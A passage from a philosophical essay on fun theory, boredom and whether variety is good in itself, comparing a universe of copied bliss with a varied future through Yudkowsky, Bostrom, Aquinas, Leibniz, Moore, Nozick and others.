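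So the supply depends on how many different lessons there are. Yudkowsky expects their number to grow far more slowly than 2ᴺ as minds get bigger, but he thinks that even N² would give a mind of fixed size more fun than it could handle. He does not specify what N measures, and how long the supply would last depends heavily on it. If N is 10¹⁵ bits, N² is 10³⁰, and at one lesson a second the supply would last 3 × 10²² years. If N is the number of concepts a person can hold, say 100,000, N² is 10 billion, and at the same rate the supply would last a little over 300 years.

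A mind may run out of memory before it runs out of lessons to learn. Suppose each lesson takes a million bits to store. A mind with 10¹⁵ bits of memory would have room for a billion lessons, and if it learned one a minute, it would be full after about 1,900 years. It would then have to add memory, forget some lessons or stop learning.

Yudkowsky favours growth. He doubts that a single human brain could hold everything people have ever learned, even with the duplicates removed, and remain intact. But forgetting would satisfy the demand for novelty just as well. A man who wiped his memory every night could discover the Rubik's Cube for the first time every morning. He would learn something each day, yet his life would be as repetitive as Peer's. Another of the 31 laws rules this out, since it holds that a life should not be a series of disconnected episodes with no long-term consequences.

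Yudkowsky offers the Busy Beaver problem as suggestive but not conclusive evidence that a mind that kept growing would not run out of deep insights. The problem concerns Turing machines, which are idealised computers that follow a table of rules. The task is to find how many steps a machine with N states, or entries in its table, can take before it stops, leaving out machines that never stop. The answers for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107. An online collaboration proved in 2024 that the answer for five is 47,176,870.

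No computer program can work out the whole list. With the list, we could tell whether any given machine would ever stop by running it for the longest time a machine of its size can run before stopping. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. Whatever methods a civilisation has will therefore always fail on some larger machine, and understanding that machine will take a new idea.

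The number of steps grows so fast that no civilisation with finite resources could get far down the list. Yudkowsky admits it is also doubtful that a life spent on slightly larger Turing machines would be exciting. One reader couldn't see how solving another arbitrary mathematical problem was better than carving another table leg. The same reader expected people to learn to copy insights directly from one brain to another, and thought an insight would then be fun only if it was new to everybody. That would use up the supply much faster. If a trillion people shared 10³⁰ lessons and each learned a new one every second, they would finish in about 32 billion years.

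### What is left to do in a solved world

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers what people would do if technology had solved every practical problem. As Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains, most earlier books described what Bostrom calls shallow utopias, where people still have problems but handle them better. For example, the government distributes scarce goods fairly, and sick people get free health care.

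In Bostrom's deeper version, machines do everything better than people, and technology can also change people's bodies and minds. This threatens much more than paid work. Someone who runs to keep fit could take a pill, and someone who studies chemistry to understand it could have a machine put the knowledge into her brain. Parents might have to admit that a robot would raise their children better. Most of what we do is a means to something else, and in this world there would usually be an easier way to get it.

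Bostrom thinks some things would still be worth having or doing. Pleasure is one, and he warns against dismissing it as trivial. Others include rich experiences, such as appreciating beauty, and activities done for their own sake. People could also give themselves artificial purposes. A golfer's goal is to get the ball into the hole herself by hitting it with a club, so a machine cannot do it for her. Other purposes come from relationships and traditions. If a friend wants you to speak at her wedding, it doesn't matter that a machine could give a better speech.

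The wedding speech seems easier to defend than golf, because it depends on what someone else wants. Golf is harder to distinguish from Peer's making table legs, since both are artificial purposes. A critic who accepts golf cannot object that the table legs are useless, because golf is useless too. She might answer that golf offers more to learn and other people to play with, but these are differences of degree.

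Bostrom also distinguishes feeling interested in something from that thing being objectively interesting. The same technology could easily make anyone fascinated by anything. Peer is never bored, and Rawls's mathematician may be enthralled by each blade of grass. If their lives still lack something, it must be because table legs and blades of grass don't deserve that much attention, and changing their brains again wouldn't help.

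It is hard to say what makes something objectively interesting, though. It might be how much there is to find in it, but people who look closely enough can find something in almost anything. One of Yudkowsky's readers defended Peer by imagining that the 89,402nd piece of wood had something crawling in it, which would force Peer to rethink his whole theory of table legs. Or the most interesting things might be the largest discoveries, in which case interest may be bound to decline. A baby learns that objects still exist when she cannot see them, and most adults never discover anything as important.

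### Removing boredom

A hedonist can reply that nothing is wrong with Peer's life. Boredom is only a feature of evolved brains, and engineers could remove it. Fun theory would then describe present human taste. Removing boredom would take one change to each mind instead of an endless supply of new experiences.

A friend of Yudkowsky's once said he wanted to spend a million years with artificial lovers. When Yudkowsky told him he would get bored, he said, without arguing for hedonism, that he would modify his brain so that he didn't. Yudkowsky was appalled. The friend gave up the idea two years later, but others hold the same view after more thought. One contributor to the discussion of fun theory would rather have an AI remove his boredom than rearrange the universe to suit a monkey's brain. He considers himself lucky to have this preference because he expects it to let him feel a wider range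 of strange and positive emotions.

The hedonist can also find support in the 31 laws. Yudkowsky says that some of the ways our world has improved would horrify Benjamin Franklin, and that a better future should at first shock us too. If so, our horror at a universe of contented table-leg carvers is poor evidence that it would be bad. One reader suggested that moral progress mostly means dropping taboos that get in the way of what people already value. On that view, Franklin could come to accept the changes that would shock him by his own standards, while someone who values discovery could not come to accept Peer's life that way. But another reader pointed out that the people who held those taboos probably thought they were fundamental values.

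Yudkowsky himself is willing to alter human minds a little. He thinks a few psychological nudges could remove most of the needless frustration between men and women, and he prefers these to artificial partners. The hedonist can ask why it is acceptable to adjust people's desires for each other but not their desire for novelty. Yudkowsky's general advice is to change the environment before changing minds, and to prefer small changes to large ones. This is good advice, but a civilisation with millions of years to experiment could follow it and still remove boredom.

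His better answer is that people have to judge a change by the values they have now. A mother would refuse a pill that would make her stop caring about her children, even if she knew she would be happier afterwards, because she wants them to do well and the pill would not help them. Her later contentment would not show that she had been wrong. Similarly, someone who wants to discover things has a reason to keep the boredom that makes her look for them. Yudkowsky takes this attitude when he defends wanting to steer his own life: "My utility function is not up for grabs."

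This answer explains why he may refuse the change, but it does not show that anybody else should refuse it. Yudkowsky concedes something similar at the end of his essay on artificial partners. He would like humanity to stay together for a while, but he cannot quite argue that this wish should bind people who do not share it. Alicorn's *Local Ordinances of Fun* (2012) uses his list as a template for a reply, and its title suggests that such rules may hold only locally.

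Parts of fun theory do not depend on taste. Any mind with a fixed amount of memory will eventually fill it or repeat itself, and the more it generalises from each experience, the sooner similar ones stop teaching it anything. Fun theory's advice on how to respond to these facts is for people who value discovery, independence and one another, and it is a good answer to the claim that such people could never enjoy an unlimited life.

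This answer is much weaker against someone designing new minds. A civilisation that creates digital people without boredom takes nothing from them, and they will never wish they could be bored. Yudkowsky's preference for a future of curious people does not show that a hedonist is mistaken to prefer one of happy people. For that, he would need an argument that a varied world is better even if nobody who lives in it cares about variety.

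## Leibniz's thousand copies of Virgil: whether variety is good in itself

Theologians considered much the same choice long before anyone imagined digital minds. They asked why a perfect creator, who could have made anything, made stones, worms and mosquitoes as well as people and angels. If an angel is better than a stone, a creator who wanted the best possible world should apparently have made only angels. Thomas Aquinas and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz both answered that a world with many kinds of things is better than one that repeats the best kind. Some of their reasons depend on God, but others might count against a monoculture even if God did not exist.

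### The angel and the stone

The answer goes back to Plato's *Timaeus*, in which a good and unjealous maker copies every one of the Forms, the eternal patterns of every possible kind of thing, so that the world lacks nothing. In the third century Plotinus described the source of the universe as an inexhaustible power that keeps producing until everything possible exists. The historian Arthur Lovejoy named this idea the principle of plenitude in his 1933 lectures. He used the name for several claims at once: that every conceivable kind of living thing exists, that no real possibility goes unrealised, and that a world is better the more things it contains.

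The first two are claims about what exists, and there is little reason to believe them without a creator who had to make everything that could exist. The last is about value, so an atheist could accept it, but it doesn't clearly favour variety. A civilisation with limited resources that wanted as many things as possible would make copies of whatever was smallest and easiest to make. An argument against monocultures therefore needs a claim about the number of kinds of things.

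Aquinas made such a claim in the thirteenth century. *Thomas Affirms Difference*, a short post on the website of the religious magazine First Things, quotes the passage from his commentary on the *Sentences*, a standard theology textbook of the time. In it, he rejects the argument that because an angel is better than a stone, two angels must be better than an angel and a stone. He agrees that an angel considered by itself is better than a stone, but holds that two natures are better than one. In his view, the perfection of the universe depends essentially on how many different natures it contains, not on how many individuals share a single nature.

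Suppose an angel is worth 100 and a stone is worth 1. Two angels then total 200, and an angel and a stone total 101, so the mixed pair is better only if having a second kind of thing adds more than 99. Aquinas's claim about the perfection of the universe suggests he would accept that it does. Taken literally, the claim implies that a trillion copies of the best life are hardly better than one.

Aquinas argued that no finite creature can fully represent God's infinite goodness, so many kinds of creature represent it better than one kind could. He adds in the *Summa contra Gentiles* that God does good to others as well as being good, so creatures resemble God more closely if they can help one another. He thought a helper must be superior to whoever receives the help, which requires creatures of unequal rank.

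Aquinas's argument about representation needs a God for creatures to represent, but a value pluralist can make a similar argument without one. A life of solitary contemplation and a life spent raising a large family each contain goods that the other lacks. If no single life can contain every good, a world needs varied lives to contain them all. But the pluralist must also hold that having every good somewhere is better than having more of the most valuable ones.

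The argument about helping depends on God even less, since helping others may be good in itself. But it doesn't require inequality, because two equals with different skills can help each other. It also doesn't rule out copying, because a civilisation could design the best small community of people who help one another and repeat it everywhere.

### Leibniz's library

In section 124 of the *Theodicy* (1710), a book that largely answers the sceptic Pierre Bayle's arguments about evil, Leibniz argues that wisdom requires variety and that multiplying a single thing, however noble, is a kind of poverty. He observes that Midas was less rich when he had only gold. He says it would be foolish to own a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil, to break all one's china to have only gold cups, to eat nothing but partridges, or always to sing airs from the same opera. He uses this argument to explain why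 God made animals, plants and lifeless bodies as well as rational beings.

Leibniz's examples are all about things people use. A reader needs only one copy of Virgil, someone who eats only partridges will tire of them, and Midas can't eat gold. So the examples show only that more of the same thing soon stops being useful to its owner. But a happy life is valuable to the person living it. If a thousand people are happy, the thousandth gets as much from her life as the first does from hers, even if their lives are exactly alike.

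Leibniz could reply that God is like the library's owner, who would find nothing new in the thousandth copy. Without God, the universe has no owner, and the comparison loses most of its force. It would regain some if a thousand different books were better than a thousand copies of Virgil even in a library that no one would ever enter.

In *The Ultimate Origin of Things*, written in 1697, Leibniz treats creation as the problem of fitting as great a variety of kinds as possible into a world of limited capacity. He compares this to a game in which a player looks for the easiest way to fill every place on a board. A civilisation with limited matter faces a similar problem, but the comparison explains how to get the most variety, not why anyone should want it. Leibniz also never had to consider a world of exact copies, because he believed that two things alike in every respect would be the same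 thing.

### Measuring diversity

It is hard to judge whether diversity is good without saying what increases it. Andy Stirling, who studies science and technology policy, applies the word to any system whose elements fall into categories. Its diversity depends on:

- variety, the number of categories;
- balance, how evenly the elements are spread among them;
- disparity, how different the categories are from one another.

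Stirling's "variety" is narrower than the everyday word, which usually covers all of these. They can also conflict. Consider two collections of 100 animals.

| | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Five species of songbird, 20 of each | 80 songbirds of one species, 10 octopuses, 10 beetles |
| Variety | 5 kinds | 3 kinds |
| Balance | Perfectly even | Uneven |
| Disparity | Low | High |

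Collection A has more variety and balance, and Collection B has more disparity. One way to combine these three properties is to measure the average difference between two animals picked at random, with the first put back before the second is picked. The chance that the two belong to different species is 80 per cent in A and 34 per cent in B. If any two species of songbird differ by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the species in B differ by 0.9, then A scores 0.08 and B scores about 0.31. If the songbirds differ by 0.4 instead, A scores 0.32 and is slightly ahead. The ranking therefore depends on a judgement about how different songbird species are from one another.

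Disparity matters most for the choice between a monoculture and a varied future. A civilisation could give each of a trillion otherwise identical minds a different serial number to remember, and every mind would be the only one of its kind. Variety and balance would be as high as possible, but this would satisfy hardly anyone who dislikes a monoculture. Yudkowsky's game with a few differently coloured pixels has the same problem.

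### The capsule, the box and the genie

Most writing on the value of diversity is about species or human groups. Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, ask whether diversity of any kind has intrinsic value. A single frog has no diversity, apart from things like the microbes in its gut, so they treat a collection as an object in its own right, which has diversity just as a person has height.

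They contrast this with Napoleon's hat, which people value because of its connection with Napoleon. The hat's value is not intrinsic, even if people want the hat for its own sake.

Baum and Owe's first thought experiment adapts the philosopher G. E. Moore's test for intrinsic value, which is to imagine a thing in isolation. The universe is about to cease to exist, but humanity can launch one space capsule that will survive for ever, and nobody will ever see what is inside. If only cups, balls and shoes are available, Baum and Owe think it would be better to send one of each than three cups, because a second cup adds less value than the first, and a third adds less again.

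This preference might resemble the attachment to Napoleon's hat, since the objects would be the last relics of human civilisation. Baum and Owe therefore replace them with a blargh, a criftula and a dombit. These objects have never existed before and can exist only inside the capsule, and nothing is known about them except that they differ from one another. Baum and Owe still prefer one of each. They would hope for the same result even if a random process chose the contents, so the value cannot come from humanity's act of choosing. They confidently conclude from their own intuitions that diversity is intrinsically valuable in at least some cases.

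Suppose, however, that each kind of unknown object is equally likely to be worth 1 or nothing. Three blarghs and a mixed set of three kinds are both worth 1.5 on average, but the three blarghs have a one in two chance of being worthless, compared with one in eight for the mixed set. Someone who dislikes risk would choose the mixed set even if they didn't care about diversity.

Baum and Owe's version with people avoids this problem. Three people will live out their lives in the capsule, and their quality of life will be the same whoever else is there. Baum and Owe still favour the more diverse group. But as with Rowland's equally happy lives inside and outside the experience machine, choosing diversity here requires giving up nothing else, so the preference doesn't show how much diversity matters.

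In Baum and Owe's second thought experiment, a box maximises the diversity of whatever goes into it without changing anything else. It could hold the Amazon rainforest or the whole human population. They are unsure whether maximum diversity is best. If diversity is good, more should be better, but too much might be like a painting so messy that it has lost its beauty. They tentatively prefer more, and suspect that too much diversity seems bad even when it does no harm because, in ordinary life, it stops ecosystems and societies from working. They also think the preference for a moderate amount may be a matter of taste, or come from our difficulty in imagining very complex things.

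It is unclear what the box should produce. Suppose everyone speaks one common language and one other. The box could give each person a second language unrelated to any other, create a rich family of related languages, or vary the number of people who speak each one. Giving everyone a completely different second language would be uniform in its own way, because each person would differ from the rest in the same way.

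Baum and Owe therefore want diversity in the overall pattern as well as in the parts. Out of 100 objects, they would choose roughly 80 to 90 kinds rather than 100, so that some kinds are more common than others. This weakens their case against moderation, since they accept "more is better" only after defining diversity to exclude a set in which every object is different.

The third thought experiment is about how much diversity matters compared with other values. A genie will rearrange the cosmos into whatever is morally best, within the laws of physics and without misunderstanding the request. Baum and Owe took the idea from debates about advanced AI. Maximising well-being might mean filling the universe with copies of a single pattern, as in the hedonium proposal, which would leave very little diversity.

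The two authors disagree here. One would use diversity only to break ties, so the genie would first maximise the other values and then choose the most diverse of the equally good results. The other would give up a little of those values for more diversity. They don't say who holds which view, but both think diversity should count for little when other intrinsic values are involved.

In the opening example of this dispute, the monoculture had a total welfare of 100 trillion and the varied future had 95 trillion, so the monoculture is better under the tie-breaker rule. The rule could still allow some variety, because two minds may have different memories while using the same resources and enjoying the same welfare. But it would exclude any difference that reduced welfare even slightly.

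A small weight for diversity can have very different effects depending on which kind of diversity matters. If the genie set aside one per cent of the resources for varied lives, it could make 10 billion different people while lowering total welfare by only 0.05 per cent. This might satisfy someone who cared about the number of kinds, but it would not satisfy someone who cared about balance among them, since two people chosen at random from the whole universe would still be identical 98 per cent of the time.

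### A planet nobody will visit

In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) asks readers to imagine a planet on the far side of the galaxy that we will never see or affect, and asks what they would hope for there. He expects them to prefer life to bare rock, and reefs, rainforests and strange animals to microbes alone. He also expects them to hope that some of its inhabitants make art, tell jokes and wonder about the stars, and that these beings disagree about what is beautiful, true and right.

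Schwitzgebel thinks this diversity is valuable for its own sake. He denies that its value is mainly aesthetic, because aesthetic value requires at least an imaginary spectator. He admits that he has not argued for his view, only described it vividly in the hope that readers already hold it.

The early steps of his story don't isolate the value of diversity, because a planet with artists and jokers differs from a planet of microbes in much more than variety. Only the last step compares diversity with uniformity, and even there diversity might seem better only because disagreement makes life more enjoyable. A fairer test would compare two planets whose inhabitants are equally well off, one with the same excellent society in every valley and one with a different excellent society in each. Some philosophers would prefer the second planet on grounds of welfare alone, because they count diversity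 of experiences as part of how well off a population is.

Schwitzgebel's story is also about a single planet. If a civilisation built the planet he hopes for, with its reefs, quarrels and philosophers, and copied it a billion times, each copy would pass his test.

His main concern is diversity in moral opinion, which is harder to defend than diversity in taste. He argues that many moral questions have no single best answer, and that the moral part of a farmer's or a civil rights lawyer's values can't be separated from their way of life. But where a question does have a right answer, more diversity means more people are wrong. A reader of his essay raised this objection using the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person and saves several. If one choice is wrong, it sounds odd to hope that some people pull the lever and others don't.

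### Bank robbers, pain and too many kinds

If diversity has intrinsic value, it should have some value wherever it occurs. The legal scholar Patrick Shin denies that racial diversity has value everywhere. He thinks it would be absurd to care about the racial mix of a gang of violent bank robbers, or of their hostages. He argues that racial diversity matters in settings such as education, so its value must depend on the setting.

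Baum and Owe imagine the robbers in the capsule, as the only survivors of the universe. They would be sorry that the survivors were violent criminals, but if that were unavoidable, they would still prefer a racially diverse gang. Shin's example is also a poor test of whether racial diversity has a small value, because people in a robbery care about getting everyone out alive. They would not care whether the robbers could sing either. Or racial diversity may add value only when combined with other things, as the idea of organic unity allows.

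Mathieu Bouville and Sahotra Sarkar describe cases in which diversity seems plainly bad. A healthy population would become more diverse if some people fell ill, and a rich one if some became poor. Baum and Owe reply that these are differences in the amount of a good thing, whereas people who value diversity usually mean different types of things. Stirling's balance is also greater when amounts are more equal.

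Pain is a harder case because it comes in different types. If three people in the capsule must suffer excruciating pain, Baum and Owe tentatively think it would be better for them all to suffer the same type. Variety would then make good things better and bad things worse. But if variety only strengthens the value things already have, three different objects with no value would be worth no more than three identical ones. Baum and Owe can keep their judgement about the blargh, criftula and dombit only if each object has some value of its own, or if diversity works differently for good and bad things.

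The philosopher Katie McShane raises a different worry by imagining a world with so many kinds of creatures, all so unlike one another, that nature has hardly any unity. Baum and Owe answer that such a world seems bad because its ecosystems would stop working. Leibniz would probably have taken the worry more seriously. He thought the best world is the richest in phenomena but also the simplest in its laws, so variety alone could not make a world good.

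### Whether people only value its usefulness

Variety is useful so often that people may like it out of habit. Different tools do different jobs, and a mixture of crops is less likely to fail all at once. The capsule example is meant to rule out any such use, but readers may not be able to set aside what they have learned from ordinary life, just as some of Weijers's students could not accept the terms of Nozick's machine.

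Baum and Owe rely on this kind of suspicion when they reject moderation in the box. They think people dislike extreme diversity partly because it usually causes trouble. But people might like moderate diversity only because it usually helps. Both intuitions could be wrong for the same reason, so Baum and Owe need another argument for trusting one over the other. They add that more of a good thing is generally better, but this assumes that diversity is good.

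As with boredom, people may have begun to value variety because it was useful, but that wouldn't show that they value it only as a means. A better test is whether they still prefer variety when it has no use. Baum and Owe compare $2 million in shares with $1 million in shares and $1 million in bonds, assuming that both portfolios have the same financial properties and the same effects on their owner's life. They think the mixed portfolio might still have some extra value. Many people would probably see no reason to prefer it, which suggests that diversity among things we want only as means is not valuable, even if diversity among lives is.

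People may also confuse the value of diversity with the value of particular things. The philosopher Neil Levy imagines a machine that painlessly turns willing members of a minority culture into members of the majority. Many people would regret losing the culture even if its former members were better off. Levy argues that diversity cannot explain all of this regret, because losing one culture among many reduces diversity only a little. People seem to value that particular culture as well.

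The same may be true of the resistance to turning Earth into hedonium, which would destroy existing cultures, species and people. Filling an empty galaxy with copies of the best life would destroy nothing of this kind, so anyone who objects to it must hold that variety itself is worth more than the welfare given up for it.

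## Moore's valuable wholes: whether parts combine into more than their sum

If variety is good in itself, a varied collection can be worth more than the sum of its members' values. G. E. Moore gave a general account of how this could happen in *Principia Ethica* (1903). In the first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, he claims that the value of a whole "bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts". Philosophers call this the principle of organic unities. An organic unity is a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values its parts have separately.

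### Seeing something beautiful

Moore's example is a person who is conscious of a beautiful object. He thinks this is of great value. The object contributes little, because a beautiful thing that nobody is aware of has comparatively little value, or perhaps none. Consciousness alone cannot account for the value either, because being conscious of something dull is worth very little. He concludes that the value belongs to the combination.

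Suppose an unseen painting is worth 1, bare consciousness is worth 1, and someone's enjoyment of the painting is worth 100. The parts account for only 2 of that 100, and the other 98 comes from combining them. Moore was certain that two bad things can also form a whole much worse than the sum of their badness. He was less sure that adding something bad could improve a good whole, but he thought it possible.

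A part of a valuable whole differs from a means to it. Eyes are a means to enjoying a painting, and under different laws of nature people might enjoy paintings without them. But nobody could enjoy a painting without being conscious, because consciousness is part of the enjoyment. Even so, Moore insisted that a part has exactly the same value inside the whole as outside it. The parts need not share the value of the whole, just as two stones are two although neither stone is two.

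The word "organic" came from followers of Hegel, who also used it for parts that depend on one another, as the organs of a body do. Moore wanted it to refer only to value. Organs can keep one another alive even if the body is worth no more than the sum of its parts. A patch of blue can be essential to a picture's value without causing any other part of the picture.

Moore used the principle against the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who argued that only pleasure is good because a world without pleasure would be worthless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore replied that pleasure might be a necessary part of everything good while other things increased the value of the whole. Many people who dislike the hedonium proposal also think that a universe without feeling would be worthless, and Moore's reply lets them hold both views.

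### Two worlds that nobody sees

Moore's isolation test, which Baum and Owe adapted for their space capsule, is to consider whether a universe containing only the thing in question would be good. This excludes the thing's effects and its relations to anything outside it. Moore applies the test in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of his book, and concludes that the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects are by far the most valuable things we know.

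His best-known use of the test is in his third chapter, *Hedonism*, where he disputes Sidgwick's claim that nobody would think it rational to create beauty in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it. Moore asks readers to imagine two worlds that nobody will ever see. One contains everything they most admire, such as mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, all in perfect proportion, and the other is a heap of filth. Moore thinks it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that we would have a duty to produce it if we could do nothing more valuable. He admits that it would be better still with people to enjoy it.

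The test is hard to carry out, because a reader who pictures the beautiful world is in a sense looking at it. Moore became less sure that unseen beauty has value. Later in the same book he said that beauty by itself has little value and may have none, and in *Ethics* (1912) he held that everything intrinsically good involves some state of consciousness. This change of view does not weaken the principle, because if an unseen painting is worth nothing, then enjoying one is an even clearer case of a whole worth more than its parts.

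Moore's isolation test makes it difficult to use his view against a monoculture. The result of the test cannot depend on what else exists, so a good life passes it whether or not there is an identical life in the next galaxy. On Moore's view, the thousandth copy must have the same intrinsic value as the first. If repetition makes a universe worse, it must do so by lowering the value of the whole collection.

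### Why searching for the best ingredient fails

Shulman imagined designers who strip a mind down to the features that produce pleasure and then copy what is left. This procedure assumes that removing one feature does not change what the others are worth. If some of a mind's value comes from how its features combine, the designers could discard the most important part without noticing.

Suppose the designers of a future have 100 units of resources to divide between pleasure and knowledge. A unit spent on pleasure yields 1 unit of value, and a unit spent on knowledge yields nothing by itself. But each unit of knowledge that is matched by a unit of pleasure in the same mind adds 4. If the designers value each ingredient separately, they will spend everything on pleasure and get 100. An even split gives 50 from the pleasure and 200 from the combination, a total of 250.

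Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, reads Mill's theory of higher pleasures as an example of a whole worth more than the sum of its parts. On this reading, reading poetry without enjoying it is worth nothing, but enjoying poetry is much better than getting the same amount of pleasure from a simple game. Someone looking for the most efficient pleasure would measure only the amount of pleasure, which is the same in both activities.

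The principle also makes the search much longer. With 25 goods, designers would need to measure only 25 things if values added up, but they would have more than 33 million combinations to consider if any combination might have value of its own, even before deciding how much of each good to include and how to arrange them. They could still look for the best complete mind or society and copy that.

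### Where the extra value belongs

Moore assigned the extra value to the whole rather than to its parts. If the parts are worth a and b, and the whole has a further value c, the total is a + b + c. Alternatively, the parts themselves may become better or worse when they combine. Hurka (1998), in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*, calls Moore's view holistic and the alternative conditional, and argues that the two views can always give the same total.

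For example, Moore thought it was better for a wicked person to suffer punishment than to escape it. Suppose the wickedness is worth −10 and the pain of punishment would normally be worth −5.

| | Wickedness | Pain | Extra value of the whole | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Punishment, holistic version | −10 | −5 | +8 | −7 |
| Punishment, conditional version | −10 | +3 | 0 | −7 |

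Both versions give the same total value, but they imply different attitudes to the punishment. On the conditional version the pain has become good, so it seems that onlookers should be glad about it. On the holistic version it remains bad, which explains why they might feel sorry for the prisoner while thinking that justice has been done. Other cases favour the conditional version. When someone achieves what she has worked towards for decades, it seems natural to say that her earlier efforts have become more valuable. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, prefers the view that even intrinsic value can vary with context, because he thinks values are essentially linked to reasons.

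The choice between the conditional and holistic versions affects how we describe a universe of copies. Suppose a thousand identical happy lives are worth less than a thousand times the value of one. On the conditional version, each person's life is worth less because of people she will never meet. On the holistic version, every life keeps its full value and the uniformity is a fault in the collection. The holistic description seems better, since having copies makes none of these people less happy, but a civilisation would make the same decision on either version.

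Some philosophers doubt that organic unities exist. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on the principle, and its main example is Schadenfreude, or pleasure in someone else's misfortune. This looks like a bad whole with a good part, the pleasure. A sceptic can answer that this kind of pleasure isn't good. They could also count enjoying a beautiful thing as one basic good, without dividing it into an object and a state of mind. The value of a whole would then equal the sum of the values of its parts, provided we started with the right units.

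### Nozick's measure

Moore's principle allows wholes to be worth more than their parts but does not predict which ones will be. Robert Nozick proposed an answer in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), where he argued that a thing's intrinsic value is its degree of organic unity. In his sense of the term, which is more specific than Moore's, a thing has more organic unity the more diverse its material is and the more tightly that material is unified. Hurka traces the same idea to Hegel and F. H. Bradley, who tried to explain many different values as forms of unity-in-difference.

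Nozick's evidence was that organic unity seems to match how people already rank things. He thought people prefer paintings that unify varied colours and themes, and scientific theories that explain many different facts. He also ranked people above animals, animals above plants, and plants above rocks (Philosophical Disquisitions, *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value*, 2021). Wang's *A Philosophical Investigation of the Myth of Organic Unity* (2007) quotes him as saying he would be more than happy if organic unity accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in intrinsic value, and that even 60 per cent would be a significant start.

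Nozick gave no formula, but one simple way to apply his idea is to score diversity and unity from 0 to 1 and multiply the two scores. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| | Diversity | Unity | Organic unity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A heap of unrelated items | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| A uniform crystal | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| An ecosystem | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| A universe of identical bliss states | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

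The heap is diverse, but its contents are unrelated. The crystal's atoms are strongly bonded, but they repeat the same regular pattern throughout. An ecosystem does well because very different species feed, shelter and compete with one another. The bliss states do worst because they are all alike and unconnected.

Nozick might have rated the bliss states' unity higher. He thought that the structure shared by several examples of the same value unifies them, so that it is "valuable that values be realized multiply". But even if their unity were 0.9, their score would rise only to 0.009, because they have almost no diversity.

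Other rankings depend on how the two scores combine. An animal's organs are less varied than the species in an ecosystem but work together more closely, so we might give the animal 0.5 for diversity and 0.9 for unity. Multiplying these gives 0.45, slightly ahead of the ecosystem. If we multiply by diversity twice, the ecosystem scores higher, 0.29 to 0.23. Wang reports a similar complaint by Hailwood, who argued in a book on Nozick that the theory lacks a detailed enough account of how unity and diversity are related. McShane's world of creatures too different to form any unity would score badly under either rule, but Nozick's theory gives no point at which more diversity would start to make a world worse.

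The evidence for the theory is also thin. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that Nozick cited writers who supported his claims about art, science and biology, but did not survey those fields or answer writers who disagreed. The blog's author finds it obvious that pleasure is good and much less obvious that organic unity is. He also rejects using organic unity to rank human lives, since people probably differ in how much they unify.

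Hurka also objects that unity can serve bad ends. Someone who carries out a complicated plan to hurt many people may be as well organised as someone who helps them, and a person in pain may still be a highly unified organism. Nozick can allow that pain and pleasure matter separately, since he accepted that organic unity was not the only value. But a hedonist can then say that the bliss universe has enough pleasure to make up for whatever unity it lacks.

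### The shape of a life and the shape of a world

The comparison between lives and worlds supports holism in a different way. Many people would rather have a life that starts badly and improves than one that starts well and declines, even if both contain the same good and bad moments. For example, a life whose four stages have welfare 2, 4, 6 and 8 seems better than one with the same stages in reverse, though both total 20. This gives Chappell another reason, besides the gamble on a longer life, to judge a life by its overall shape.

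Chappell also discusses an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had people put their hands in very cold water for 60 seconds. A longer trial added 30 seconds during which the water warmed slightly but was still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, most people chose the longer one. Kahneman and his colleagues called this a mistake, because extra pain can only make an experience worse. Chappell thinks we should believe people who say that the longer trial was less unpleasant overall. But the mild ending may have made them forget how bad the first minute was, and he admits that neither side can settle this without assuming its own conclusion.

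Chappell applies the same idea to worlds. Laughter is good in itself but can spoil a funeral, and he borrows Hurka's example of mediocre paintings that lower the quality of a collection of masterpieces. Similarly, adding people with mediocre but worthwhile lives might make a flourishing world worse. But he thinks a world of only a hundred excellent lives would probably benefit from more people, even if they were slightly worse off, partly because a hundred people can't provide much diversity. He also suggests that several things together count for less the more alike they are, which is a direct reason against the monoculture.

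One objection to holism about populations is that if mediocre lives can make a world worse, adding enough of them could be worse than adding a few unhappy ones. Chappell accepts this implication, noting that a life barely worth living may differ only slightly from one just below that level. His reply is much less convincing if the unhappy lives contain serious suffering.

The moments of a life are also connected in ways that the lives in a world may not be. A person remembers her early failures, and her later success may be what she was working for. Identical societies in separate galaxies share no memories or projects and are related only by being alike. Comparing a world to a life therefore gives us more reason to care about how people in one society fit together than about whether distant societies resemble one another.

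### Distant facts and convenient numbers

Holism can make the value of something nearby depend on facts very far away. Chappell quotes Bostrom's remark that it would be odd if brains in distant galaxies affected whether a brain here produces experience. A holist can agree, because she thinks distant brains affect only how much an experience adds to the value of the world, not whether anyone has it or how it feels.

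But she still has a practical problem. Suppose a new colony would be worth 100 if nothing like it existed and only 10 if a similar one already did, perhaps in a region whose light will never reach us. If there is a one-in-two chance that a similar colony exists, founding the new one is worth 55 on average, and the founders can never find out whether its value is 100 or 10. The total view assumes separability, which means that the founders could ignore colonies their decision doesn't affect.

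Holism also risks fitting any intuition. Suppose we think the parts of a whole are worth a and b, and want the whole to be worth W. We can always set the extra value c at W − a − b. Moore's principle allows one person, who feels that a universe of identical lives is terrible, to give c a huge negative value, and another, who sees nothing wrong with it, to set c at zero.

Chappell answers a version of this objection by saying that ethics has to revise general principles and judgements about particular cases to fit each other. He accepts that adding up lives is the simpler theory, but thinks it may be too simple. This is a reasonable defence of holism in general, but it doesn't help much in choosing between versions of it. Nozick's measure would be less flexible if the scores for diversity and unity, and the rule for combining them, were fixed before anyone looked at the cases.

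### Copying the best whole

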